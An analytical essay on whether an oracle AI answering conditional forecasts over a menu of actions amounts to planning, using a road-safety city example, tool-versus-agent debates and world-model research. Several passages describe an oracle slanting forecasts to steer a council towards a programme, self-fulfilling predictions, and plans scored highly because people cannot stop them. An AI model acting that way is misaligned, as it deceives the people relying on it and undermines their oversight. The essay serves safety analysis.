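# Whether answering conditional questions over a menu of actions amounts to planning

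## What an oracle, a conditional question and a plan are

In AI safety, an oracle is usually defined as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, a definition Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). It affects the world only through the people or programs that read its answers. Bostrom, a philosopher, suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the web forum LessWrong.

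An oracle is attractive because people can use a very capable system while still taking all the actions themselves. But they can also ask it what would happen under each of their options, then take the one with the best predicted outcome. It is unclear whether an oracle that answers all of those questions has only informed the decision or has in effect done the planning.

Definitions of an oracle differ on whether it can pursue goals. The 2012 definition restricts the system's output but not its internal workings. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) adds that an oracle does not autonomously pursue goals. A system could meet the first definition and fail the second by answering every question while slanting its answers to serve a goal of its own. The 2012 definition is more useful here because requiring an oracle to have no goals would settle much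 of the dispute by definition.

### A city with eight programmes

Suppose a city has a target for cutting road deaths and can afford one of eight safety programmes. For each programme, it asks an oracle, "If we adopted this programme, how likely is it that we would meet the target?" A conditional question is one of this form, "If we did X, how likely is outcome Y?" The menu is the full list of actions the city asks about, in this case the eight programmes. A branch is one programme together with its forecast.

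The true answers are 50% for programme A, 25% for programme B and 10% for each of the other six, C to H. These can add up to 135% because they are separate forecasts about eight possible futures, only one of which will happen.

The "if" in a conditional question can be read in several ways. If cities mostly adopt programme H after a run of bad years, then adoption is evidence that a city's roads are dangerous, even if H saves lives. A forecaster who reported the success rate among adopters would therefore underrate H. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a 2012 LessWrong thread, raised this problem for any machine that predicts the results of actions. The machine might be working out what follows if people carry out the action, what follows if the computation outputs that action, or what one could infer about the world from the fact that people eventually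 took it. The city's forecasts are causal, so the 50% figure is the chance of success that adopting A would bring about.

The city also needs a decision rule to get from the eight forecasts to an action. The rule "take the highest" leads to A. The council could instead discard everything under 20% and let the mayor pick between A and B on cost. Or it could hold a lottery weighted by the forecasts, in which A would win about 37% of the time and each of the 10% programmes about 7%. Under the "random-max" rule in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), a decision maker with several forecasters picks one at random to believe, then acts on that forecaster's most attractive prediction. Under all of these rules, something compares the branches and picks one. This comparison is the selection step, and either a committee or a line of code can perform it.

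These ideas originated outside AI. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) recounts that the economist Robin Hanson coined the term "decision markets" for prediction markets in which experts forecast events conditional on some policy being adopted. In these markets too, the experts supply the conditional forecasts and somebody else makes the decision.

Some safety proposals restrict the questions as well as the output. A factual-only filter lets people ask an oracle what is or will be the case, but not what to do. They could ask "How many people died at junctions last year?" but not "Which programme should we adopt?" The closest current design is the Scientist AI, a proposed system that only assigns probabilities to statements. Its designers, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, admit only statements that assert something true or false about the world (*Safety from Honesty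 in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, 2026). A claim that it rains in Montreal on a given day in 2030 qualifies, but "Red is the best color" would have to be rewritten as a claim about who prefers red.

Each query to that system, however, has two parts: a statement and a context in which to assess it. The design explicitly allows predictions about the consequences of given actions, so the city can ask about "the city meets its target" in the context "the city adopts A", and can make the seven other queries like it. It can therefore get every number it needs to work out which programme to adopt, even if it may not ask that question directly.

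### Karnofsky's loop

The clearest early statement of the problem is in an exchange between Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. In a phone call on 10 May 2011, Karnofsky suggested that if a computer could calculate how the world would look after different actions, its designers could have it report the results instead of acting on them. Three days later he set out the idea by email as a two-line program. The first line applies a prediction function to some data and a hypothetical action, and the second prints the prediction.

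Karnofsky sent a longer version on 18 May, in his correspondence with Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). He modelled it on Google Maps, which proposes a route and leaves the driving to the user. The program first turns the user's request into a function that scores outcomes. It then uses a fixed body of data to predict the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome, and reports the action with the highest score. A display breaks that action into parts and shows the predictions for different times and under different assumptions. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function would need abilities beyond those of the people and computers of 2011. When he asked which function Tallinn would worry about, Tallinn also named the prediction function.

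A year later, in a critique of the Singularity Institute (a research group working on AI risk), Karnofsky turned this into a distinction between tools and agents. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent executes the action. He argued that a tool would be much safer because it would have no reason to mislead anyone. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Institute preferred to call the design a "planning Oracle" and thought it had hidden dangers. Karnofsky himself had described his program as a form of oracle in 2011, but by 2012 he was contrasting tools with oracles, because people in the discussions he had seen pictured an oracle as an agent locked in a box.

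Karnofsky's tool does the whole search, comparing the actions and returning the best one. An oracle that answers the city's eight questions does only part of that search.

| Line of the loop | Karnofsky's tool | The city and its oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Fix what counts as a good outcome | The tool, from the user's request | The city, when it sets the target |
| List the possible actions | The programmer, in advance | The city, when it writes the menu |
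| Predict the outcome of each action | The tool | The oracle |
| Score each outcome | The tool | The city, though little may be left to do |
| Keep the best action | The tool | The city |
| Report | The tool: one action, with an explanation | The oracle: eight probabilities |
| Carry the action out | The user | The city |

The oracle, in other words, runs the two-line program of 13 May eight times over.

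Suppose the city cares only about the target, so that meeting it is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. The expected score of a programme is then 1 × (chance of meeting the target) + 0 × (chance of missing it), which is just the oracle's forecast. The forecasts already serve as scores, and all that remains is to find the largest of the eight. If the city also cares about money, and A costs four times as much as B, someone still has to weigh cost against the chance of meeting the target, which the oracle has not done. How much of the loop the oracle runs therefore depends partly on how closely the outcome in the question matches what the asker wants.

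Writing the menu is the other large task left to the city. Eight programmes fit on a page, but most practical problems have far too many possible actions to list. Even a route planner does not check every route. Yudkowsky pointed out that the standard approach is a search method such as A*, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to try promising routes first. For problems of that size, someone or something has to propose candidates. If the machine proposes them, it is no longer just answering conditional questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of the Scientist AI, also draws this distinction. It warns that asking the system for action plans could introduce a degree of agency, which questions in general need not do.

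The asker doesn't have to be a person, either. In 2011, Tallinn worried that someone could connect the predictor to a trivial "master" program that queries it repeatedly and acts on the answers. His example was a program asking which packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. When Tallinn asked whether adding such a loop would be easy, Karnofsky replied "Probably though not definitely". More recent designs make the same connection deliberately and try to control it. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a Scientist AI arrangement in which separate software, the scaffold, receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes actions such as deploying a software patch, while the predictor forecasts their consequences. The scaffold has the same role as the city in the table.

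### Three senses of "planning"

Whether the oracle has planned depends on what planning is, and people use the word in at least three ways.

In AI research, planning usually means finding an action by comparing predicted consequences. In *Schema* (2026), for example, an AI agent faced with an unfamiliar puzzle game writes its understanding of the game as a program and uses that program as a simulator. The agent specifies a target and runs a search, such as breadth-first or A*, for a series of moves that reaches the target in simulation, without making any real moves. In Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), a learned prediction function and a reward function similarly make up a "planning world" that defines the best policy. In both cases, the predictor is one component of the system, which plans by searching with it.

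By that standard, the city's case plainly involves planning, because making eight forecasts and finding the largest is a small exhaustive search. It remains open whether the oracle, the city, or the two together did the planning. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) allows for the last answer. Its notion of "agentic planning" does not exclude a planner made up of many interacting systems, none of which plans by itself, though Carlsmith concedes that the distinctions here quickly become unclear.

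In a second sense, an oracle plans if it steers, meaning that it gives an answer because of what people will do on reading it rather than because the answer is accurate. An oracle would be steering if it knew that the true figure for programme A was 50% but reported 20% so that the city would adopt B. Bengio and colleagues base their whole design on the difference between honestly predicting what actions would lead to and making predictions in order to influence what happens. Human experts steer too. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* gives the example of a company's product division, which can misreport the demand for certain products to get more of the research budget.

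An oracle can steer events with accurate answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Either 10% or 90% would be accurate once announced, because the announcement itself changes the startup's chances. Heitzig considers choosing between those answers an act. The founder asked only one question and had no menu of actions, so an oracle can plan in this sense without anyone comparing branches. Conversely, a predictor can forecast other people's plans, and even the effects of its own answers, without choosing those answers for their effects.

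The third sense comes from the philosophy of action. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman treats having a plan as being committed to act. The planner should not reconsider the plan without good reason, must rule out options that conflict with it, and must work out the means. A council that has voted for A has such a plan, so it stops negotiating over B and starts looking for engineers. The day before the vote, it had eight forecasts but no plan in this sense. *Schema* also separates commitment from search. After the search returns a series of moves, the agent decides whether to commit to them, refine the search or investigate further.

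An oracle that only answers questions does not commit the city to anything, and neither does Karnofsky's tool. This is less clear if the council has passed a standing order to adopt whichever programme scores highest. The council has then committed itself before the forecasts exist, and the oracle's report determines which programme it must adopt.

Disputes over menu-answering oracles arise largely because writers have different senses of planning in mind, so both sides can be right about the same eight numbers. Someone who says the planning is all but done, because only a trivial comparison of the forecasts remains, is thinking of search. Someone who replies that the forecasts would have been the same had the city thrown them away is denying that the oracle chose its output for an effect.

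## The case that it is planning: only the choice is left to make

People who say that answering conditional questions over a menu is planning argue that the answers leave only the choice to be made. Choosing well among eight safety programmes requires knowing enough about roads, drivers and budgets to foresee what each would lead to. An oracle that accurately forecasts all eight outcomes has supplied that knowledge, and anyone who can find the largest of eight numbers can do the rest. If the city's engineers added a line of code that automatically adopted the top programme, most people would call the combined system a planner, even though the new line would contain no knowledge of roads.

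### The same work in an adviser as in an agent

Yudkowsky argued along these lines in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, his 2012 answer to Karnofsky. He listed four things that Karnofsky said the tool would do without saying how: understand what the user wanted, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain that plan to the user. An agent must do all of these except explain the plan. Yudkowsky therefore expected an adviser and an agent to be much more alike internally than externally, and he thought building either one safely would take nearly the same team.

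He used the Rubik's Cube to show how hard the search can be. Anyone can work out where a given series of turns leads, but by his account it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 turns, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. An oracle that answered "If we made these turns, would the cube be solved?" would leave almost all of the planning undone. The claim that only the choice is left is strongest when the menu is short and the consequences are hard to predict, as with the city's eight options.

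A plan can be hard to explain. If a user asks why a chess computer such as Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. Designers might respond by grading the system on how closely users' beliefs end up matching reality. But a system can score well on that measure by making statements that come true because users believe them. In an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the machine answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and dies, which makes the forecast correct and ends the disease at no cost. The city avoids part of this problem because a column of eight probabilities needs much less explaining than a plan does, but a forecast can still change the outcome it describes.

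An adviser's internal similarity to an agent doesn't settle whether it plans. Yudkowsky admitted he had made little progress in saying precisely what people gain when a human approves a machine's suggestion. His argument shows that the adviser does most of the work an agent does, but leaves open how much it matters that a human makes the final choice.

### Searching for plans that work

In *Tools versus agents*, also from 2012, Stuart Armstrong extended the comparison by imagining that people ask a superintelligent tool for ways to prevent human suffering. He expected a very long list, full of variations on killing or lobotomising everyone, on which the good plans might not appear. People tend to picture a short list instead, with "kill all humans" next to "cure all diseases", from which they would pick the cure. The plans would also be hard to judge, because an efficient one is more likely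 to consist of funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician or typing a long series of commands. People would therefore depend on the tool's own summary of each plan. They could not design a good summariser by comparing summaries and keeping the best, because they would not know what each one summarised.

The city faces a mild version of this, because a single probability leaves out most of what would happen. Programme A might cut deaths by making the centre so slow to drive through that its shops close, and the city couldn't tell that from the 50%. It can ask about side effects, but somebody has to think of each one first, and each takes eight more questions.

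Armstrong also pointed out that a tool's plan works only if people carry it out. An agent could follow a plan to kill people one after another, but the same plan would fail if a tool proposed it, because the tool's users would grow suspicious after the second death and stop. The plans that score best are therefore the ones that people will not want to stop, or cannot stop in time.

The same pressure acts on the city's forecasts. Suppose a programme would meet the target 90% of the time if completed, but residents would get it cancelled 70% of the time. If a cancelled programme never meets the target, the accurate forecast is 0.3 × 90% = 27%, and a weaker but more popular programme can have a higher forecast. This just makes the forecasts realistic when council staff wrote the eight programmes being compared, but with a billion machine-written plans, choosing the highest forecast would tend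 to favour plans that are unusually good at keeping people from objecting. A commenter on Armstrong's post replied that a tool isn't trying to get its plans accepted and only reports which ones would score well. It seems right that the tool has no such aim, but the ranking favours acceptable plans even if nothing in the system is meant to do so.

In 2022 the LessWrong writer Raemon published a paraphrased conversation with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, under the title *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources and power, because large projects need them, and most ways of acquiring power are bad for people. This problem arises before anyone acts on a plan, and without any agent. Wentworth argues that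 "the hard part lives in the choosing of the plans", so an oracle that searches for a working plan runs into the same difficulty as an agent. Raemon doubts that people screening the plans could always tell which are bad, and expects that they would have to read a great many before reaching a good one.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that the argument proves too much. He substituted other tasks for curing cancer, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same structure, but it fails for chess, where programs search for winning moves and do no harm. Ngo guessed that it also fails for solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers. Something besides the argument's structure must explain why searching for a cancer cure would be dangerous. Ngo suspected that machines could outdo people at a lot of science while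 remaining much less agentic than people, because evolution selected humans very hard for agency and much less for abstract thought.

Other commenters said the difference was the range of actions each system considers. A chess program considers only legal moves, and its designers can state exactly what counts as winning. A general system that knows about the outside world might also consider blackmailing the grandmaster it is playing.

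That exchange bears on the city's case because a menu that people wrote is a lot like a list of legal moves. Council staff thought of all eight programmes, so a monstrous plan can't be among them unless the staff put it there. Wentworth's argument therefore has little force against the city's eight questions. It has more force when a menu entry leaves a lot open. "Adopt programme C" might cover many ways of carrying out C, and if the city asks the oracle to find the best one, the oracle is doing the search again. When people really have written the whole menu, the case that the oracle plans has to rest on the forecasts themselves.

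### Forecasts as action values

The forecasts have a standard name in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. Researchers there call the expected final result of taking an action its action value, and write it Q(s, a) for action a in situation s. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The greedy policy always takes the action with the highest value:

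greedy choice in s = the action a with the largest Q(s, a)

As long as the city cares only about the target, its eight forecasts are action values, such as Q(today, A) = 0.5 and Q(today, B) = 0.25. Taking the action with the highest value is the greedy policy. Anyone who knows the eight values and the decision rule can predict what the city will do, barring a tie, so the city's choice adds no information.

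Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a chess player this way. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, a very strong chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict these roughly 15 billion estimates. To play, a simple program uses the network to predict the chance of winning after each legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and makes the move with the highest prediction. The program's part takes no skill at chess and could be done by hand. Without explicitly searching through lines of play, the system reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles.

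Much of the planning happened in Stockfish, which searched through future moves to produce the estimates that the network learned to approximate. The approximation is imperfect. In a tournament among programs, the network rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish that produced its training estimates rated 2711. Extra search also helps when forecasts are imperfect. AlphaZero, an earlier chess program, rated 1992 when it used only its network for judging positions, and 2470 when it also searched through 400 simulated continuations. Picking the action with the highest value is always easy, but it completes the planning only if the values are good. With perfect values, further search would add nothing.

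When the answers are good, having a person choose among them may even make the result worse. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* recounts the history of "advanced chess", in which human players work with computers. For a time, people improved on the machine's play by choosing among its suggested moves. From around 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting their human opponents' mistakes. Gwern describes drivers who follow a route planner as its "appendages", and expects competition to remove people from such decisions. If a human check takes half the time of each decision, a faster machine can at most double the speed of the whole process.

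### Next year's choice inside this year's answer

So far each programme has led straight to an outcome. Most real choices lead to further choices, so the value of an action depends on how the asker will make those later choices.

Suppose the city's target is two years away, and this year it can afford either X or Y. X is a set of speed cameras, which gives a 40% chance of meeting the target whatever the city does next year. Y is a survey of every junction, which saves nobody by itself. After the survey, the city could rebuild the most dangerous junctions, for a 70% chance of meeting the target, or rebuild junctions in the districts that complain most, for a 20% chance. In the past it has followed its surveys only one time in five. Under those old habits, Y gives

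0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%.

Two oracles can agree about everything on the roads but make different assumptions about the city's choice next year. The one that assumes the old habits will report 40% for X and 30% for Y, and the city will buy cameras. The other assumes a good choice, so it will report 70% for Y, and the city will commission the survey.

Accuracy decides which assumption the oracle should make. The question was what would happen if the city did Y, and that depends on what the city would really do next year. If it would go back to its old habits, the answer is 30%. But suppose the council has a standing order to consult the oracle every year and take the highest forecast. Next year the oracle will report 70% for the dangerous junctions and 20% for the complaining districts, and the city will rebuild the dangerous junctions. The accurate forecast for Y today is therefore 70%.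 To get there, the oracle has to work out next year's menu, its own answers to that menu, and which answer will be the highest:

Q(this year, Y) = the larger of Q(next year, dangerous junctions) and Q(next year, complaining districts) = 70%

This is a selection step, and the oracle has performed it. The city still chooses between X and Y, but one of the two numbers it received is based on a plan for next year that the oracle worked out and did not report.

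I think this is the strongest argument on this side because it requires only that the oracle is accurate and that the city keeps consulting it. It applies even if the oracle has no goals and doesn't search for strange plans.

The work hidden from the city grows quickly with the number of years, though the city still sees only eight numbers. With eight programmes to choose from every year, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences over five years and more than a billion over ten. An oracle can avoid listing them all by working backwards from the last year, but it still has to find the best option in every situation the city might reach.

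Some problems are too unpredictable to plan fully in advance. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argued that a full plan for a research project, for example, would have to cover every possible experimental result and would be far too large to write down. An oracle asked for such a plan might find nothing or run out of time. It could instead propose a plan that includes another reasoning system to run as events unfold, or it could give one step at a time and ask what happened. In the last case, people would consult it at every step, and the commenter thought that calling it an oracle would mainly serve to reassure them.

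Armstrong noticed in 2012 that plans tend to score better if the AI keeps overseeing them. The junction survey shows why. If the menu listed "do Y and keep consulting the oracle" and "do Y and stop consulting it" as separate entries, the forecasts would be 70% and 30%. A city that chose the option with the higher forecast would commit itself to further consultation, even if the oracle did not have the goal of being consulted.

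The problem would soon return even if the oracle always assumed the city's old habits. Suppose the city asks its questions, adopts the best choice in every situation as its new habit, and then asks again, with the oracle now assuming the new habits. Repeating these steps is called policy iteration in reinforcement learning.

| Round | Habits the forecasts assume | X | Y | Best choice now | Best choice next year, after Y |
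|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follows surveys one time in five | 40% | 30% | X | Dangerous junctions |
| 2 | Always rebuilds dangerous junctions after a survey | 40% | 70% | Y | Dangerous junctions |
| 3 | Does Y, then rebuilds dangerous junctions | 40% | 70% | Y | Dangerous junctions |

The third round changes nothing, so the city has found its best policy. With exact forecasts and a finite number of situations and actions, no round can leave the city worse off, and the process always ends at a best policy. The oracle in this version only forecasts the results of habits it is given, and the city compares the forecasts. Together they run a standard planning algorithm, even though the oracle never looks for a good choice.

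The city can keep next year's choice out of the forecast by specifying in the question how it will choose later: "If we did Y, and afterwards chose as we have over the past ten years, how likely would we be to meet the target?" The answer is 30%, and the oracle can reach it without a selection step. But if the city means to choose better next year, that answer describes a future the city does not intend, and could lead the city to buy the cameras.

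### Predictors that became planners

Engineers have added selection steps to systems that learned only to predict. In robotics the predictor is usually a "world model", a network that forecasts what will follow from an action. The survey *Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists comparing the predicted results of candidate actions as one of the three main uses of such models. *World Action Planner* (2026), a recent example, checks an overall plan in predicted runs, then compares nearby actions to choose the next move. It succeeded 70% of the time on one robot task and 60% on another.

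Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) showed in *V-JEPA 2* that such a system needs little besides prediction. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to fill in hidden parts of each clip. They then used under 62 hours of robot video to train a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict how a scene changes when a robot arm moves. They gave it no task or reward. The system could then pick up and place objects when given images of the desired results, using arms in two laboratories where the team had collected no training data.

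Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, scaled the approach up to 8 billion parameters and spelled out the selection step. For each candidate sequence of movements, the network predicts an abstract description of the final scene. The planner then takes the sequence whose predicted final scene lies closest to the goal image:

chosen sequence = the one with the smallest distance between predicted scene and goal

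There are too many action sequences to try them all, so the planner samples some, keeps the promising ones and samples again near them. Unlike the city's oracle, it generates its own menu as it goes. Across more than 50,000 trials, the team kept each robot's planning settings fixed, except that the planner looked further ahead on harder tasks. Planning worked better with models that had lower prediction error. In simulation, only models with at least 2 billion parameters and a large training budget could solve the tasks that involved moving objects. With smaller models, the robot often opened its gripper by accident and dropped what it was holding. Since the planning method stayed the same, the improvement came from better forecasts, which is what we would expect if success depends mostly on the forecasts.

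Other experiments changed one component at a time. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) replaced the predictor in an existing system while keeping the same measure of distance to the goal, and tested robot arms on 108 cases of reaching, picking, rotating and placing. *D-JEPA* (2026) kept the V-JEPA 2-AC planner and improved how the system ranks its candidate actions.

The results are weaker for software that operates a computer. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) describes WebDreamer, a system that uses a language model to predict what would follow from actions on a website. On three benchmarks, it beat systems that act without looking ahead, and it was four to five times as efficient as exploring the real pages by tree search. In *Computer-Using World Model*, Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to draw the screen that would follow from an action in Word, Excel or PowerPoint.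 An unchanged agent proposed several actions, looked at the predicted screens and chose one of the actions. All four agents tested improved slightly, but most did worse with written descriptions added to the pictures than with the pictures alone.

In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) then tested how much perfect forecasts would help. On 360 desktop tasks, a language model proposed three actions at each step, and the same model, acting as judge, picked one. To produce the forecasts, the team saved the state of the computer, carried out each action, took screenshots, and restored the saved state, so the judge saw what would actually follow from each action. The team repeated the test with a tutorial for each task, and also tried WebDreamer's written forecasts. The table gives the results for a 32-billion-parameter model that looked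 two steps ahead and had 15 steps to finish each task.

| Study | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Slot-JEPA* | Better predictor | 35.2% | 58.3% |
| *D-JEPA* | Better ranking of actions, on two physical tasks | 64.0% | 81.0% |
| Guan and colleagues | Predicted screens added, GPT-4o as agent | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | WebDreamer's forecasts added, no tutorial | 43.8% | 40.1% |
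| Nguyen and colleagues | True future screens added, no tutorial | 43.8% | 48.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | True future screens added, with tutorial | 51.7% | 51.6% |

The last two rows are evidence against the claim that only a trivial choice remains. Perfect foresight added about four points without a tutorial and nothing with one. Nguyen and colleagues used another AI model to sort 2,116 failed attempts by cause. The most common cause was that the system did not recognise whether the task was complete, and it sometimes stopped early when the screen showed unfinished work. They cite *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) for a similar result with agents in simulated physical settings. All their judges came from one family of fairly small models and had no special training for judging, so stronger judges might make better use of the screenshots.

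The selection step is simpler for the robot planners than for the desktop agents. Zholus and colleagues' planner turns every forecast into a distance from the goal, so it only has to find the smallest number. The desktop judge gets a picture of the future and has to judge whether that future is good. The city is like the robot planners, because it put its goal into the question and gets back probabilities of reaching it. If it had asked "What would the roads look like if we adopted programme A?" for each programme, it would have received eight long descriptions, and comparing them would have been a substantial part of the planning.

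### Agents that contain predictors

Predictors can easily become planners, and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, planners must contain predictors. The theorem covers any agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals in an environment with finitely many situations and fixed rules. Such an agent's choices determine an approximate model of what each action does, and anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can recover that model.

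The method works by offering the agent bets. To learn how often pressing a button opens a door, an experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can bet that the door will open at most 60 times in the next 100 presses, or that it will open more than 60 times, and its first move shows which bet it has picked. A competent agent picks the more likely option. The experimenter repeats this with different thresholds, and if the agent switches from "more than" to "at most" at around 70, the door opens about 70% of the time.

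For an outcome with true probability p, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the model of an agent that can handle 51-step goals can be recovered to within about 10.5 percentage points. At 501 steps, the error is at most 3.3 points. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

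The original proof assumed that the agent sees its whole environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the result requires a failure rate below one half and gives a somewhat less accurate model.

The exception is an agent that pursues only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if every choice is the best possible. The link between acting well and predicting well therefore appears only when goals take several steps, much as the city's oracle had to make its own choice only when the target was two years away.

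The theorem supports Yudkowsky's view that advisers and agents need much the same knowledge. It also fits a triangle that Richens and colleagues describe, in which a goal and a model of the world determine a policy, and a policy and a goal determine the model. The city supplies the goal and the oracle supplies the model, so the best policy is already determined, except when there are ties. But the theorem starts from a capable agent and shows that its behaviour contains a model of the world. It doesn't show that the agent uses that model to plan, and it gives no reason to think that a system which only predicts has goals of its own.

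## The case that it is not planning: true answers do not depend on what they cause

People who deny that the oracle plans can accept that the city and the oracle plan together, since their claim is only that giving the eight forecasts isn't planning. A planner chooses its output for the effects that output will have. But the true answer to "If we adopted programme A, how likely is it that we would meet the target?" is 50% whether the city follows the forecast, ignores it or does the opposite.

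### The reaction test

In a 2025 LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter claimed that a system is an agent if people act on its advice "in any way". Someone objected that whether a model is an agent must depend on how people train it, not on how they use it. Someone else suggested that the model might not be an agent but that "the model + the way it is used" might be.

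A later comment proposed testing whether a system's output changes when people intend to react to it differently. Powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, even if people try to prevent those outcomes. An agent's output therefore has to change when people's intended reactions change. An oracle's output depends on a criterion such as truth, which has nothing to do with how people react. If people react differently to the same answer, they get a different outcome.

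Suppose one oracle is honest and another is steering the city towards programme B. The table shows what each would report if the council chose the programme with the highest forecast, and if it distrusted the oracle so much that it chose the one with the lowest.

| City's decision rule | Honest forecasts for A, B and each of C to H | City adopts | Forecasts that steer towards B | City adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
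| Take the highest | 50%, 25%, 10% | A | 20%, 25%, 10% | B |
| Take the lowest | 50%, 25%, 10% | One of C to H | 50%, 5%, 10% | B |

The steering oracle adjusts its forecasts to the council's rule and gets B both times. The honest oracle reports the same numbers both times, so the rule determines the outcome. This matters for safety because a council with an honest oracle can change the outcome by changing how it uses the answers. A steering oracle that learns of the change can adjust its forecasts to cancel the effect.

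In this simple form, however, the test gives the wrong result for the two-year example. The accurate forecast for the junction survey was 30% if the city kept to its old habits and 70% if it had a standing order to follow the oracle next year, so the honest answer depends on how people will react to the oracle's later answers. The oracle isn't steering here, because next year's choice is part of what the question asks about, but the test doesn't distinguish this case from steering.

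### Adapting because of the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a causal definition of agency that helps to separate the two cases. It defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge something else if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

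Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. Choosing right therefore leads to the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%

and choosing left does so with probability 30%. If an experimenter changes the 90% to 10% and the mouse learns of it, the mouse starts choosing left. The experimenter can then check why it adapted by making its choice irrelevant to where it ends up. After that, moving the cheese makes no difference to what the mouse chooses. An output counts as a decision if it responds to changes in what it leads to, and stops responding once somebody cuts off its effects.

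A similar check works on the oracle. Suppose nobody at the city reads its report on the cameras and the survey. If the city changes its habits for next year, the honest forecast for the survey still moves from 30% to 70%, because the fact it describes has changed. An oracle that slants its forecasts to get the survey commissioned has nothing to gain by slanting a report nobody reads.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how much of it one includes. An existing thermostat would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. For most systems that learn from rewards, they likewise count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, because it no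 longer changes.

This supports the commenter who said that training matters. An oracle rewarded for how satisfied councils were would have learned different forecasts if councils had reacted differently, while one trained only to match old accident records would not. A finished model could still fail the test, though, if it were capable enough to read about the city's decision rule and adjust its answers without further training.

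### The oracle alone, and the oracle with the city

One of their worked examples nearly matches the city's case. In an "actor-critic" system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic reports the expected reward of every available action and the actor follows its advice. The critic's report is a list of conditional forecasts, and the actor does what the city does when it takes the highest. The actor's objective is the critic's figure for the action it takes, Q(A). The critic's objective is accuracy:

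critic's score = −(R − Q(A))²

Here R is the reward that actually follows. The score is zero when the forecast for the chosen action is exactly right, and negative otherwise.

The method in *Discovering Agents* finds two agents in this system. The actor responds to how the world works only through the critic's figures, while the critic responds directly because its accuracy depends on how the world works. So the definition doesn't entirely exclude the oracle from being an agent. An oracle trained for accuracy, taken together with its training, is an agent whose objective is a good score. It still has that objective if its report is kept from the city but read by a grader. Whether the oracle could raise its score by influencing the city depends on how the scoring works.

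This difficulty does not arise when the definition is applied to the city and the oracle together. In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned this kind of analysis because an apparently reasonable diagram of an actor-critic system shows only the critic as an agent, which implies that nothing in the system is trying to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues agree that this conclusion would be wrong. When they redraw the actor and the critic as a single unit, the unit has an incentive to control both the state of the world and the reward. The city and the oracle likewise adapt as a pair to best meet the target. If programme A stopped working, the honest oracle would lower its forecast and the city would adopt B.

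They add that what counts as a decision depends on which variables someone has put in the model. The commenter who said that every oracle whose answers people follow is an agent was therefore right about the oracle and its users as one system, but that does not make the oracle alone an agent.

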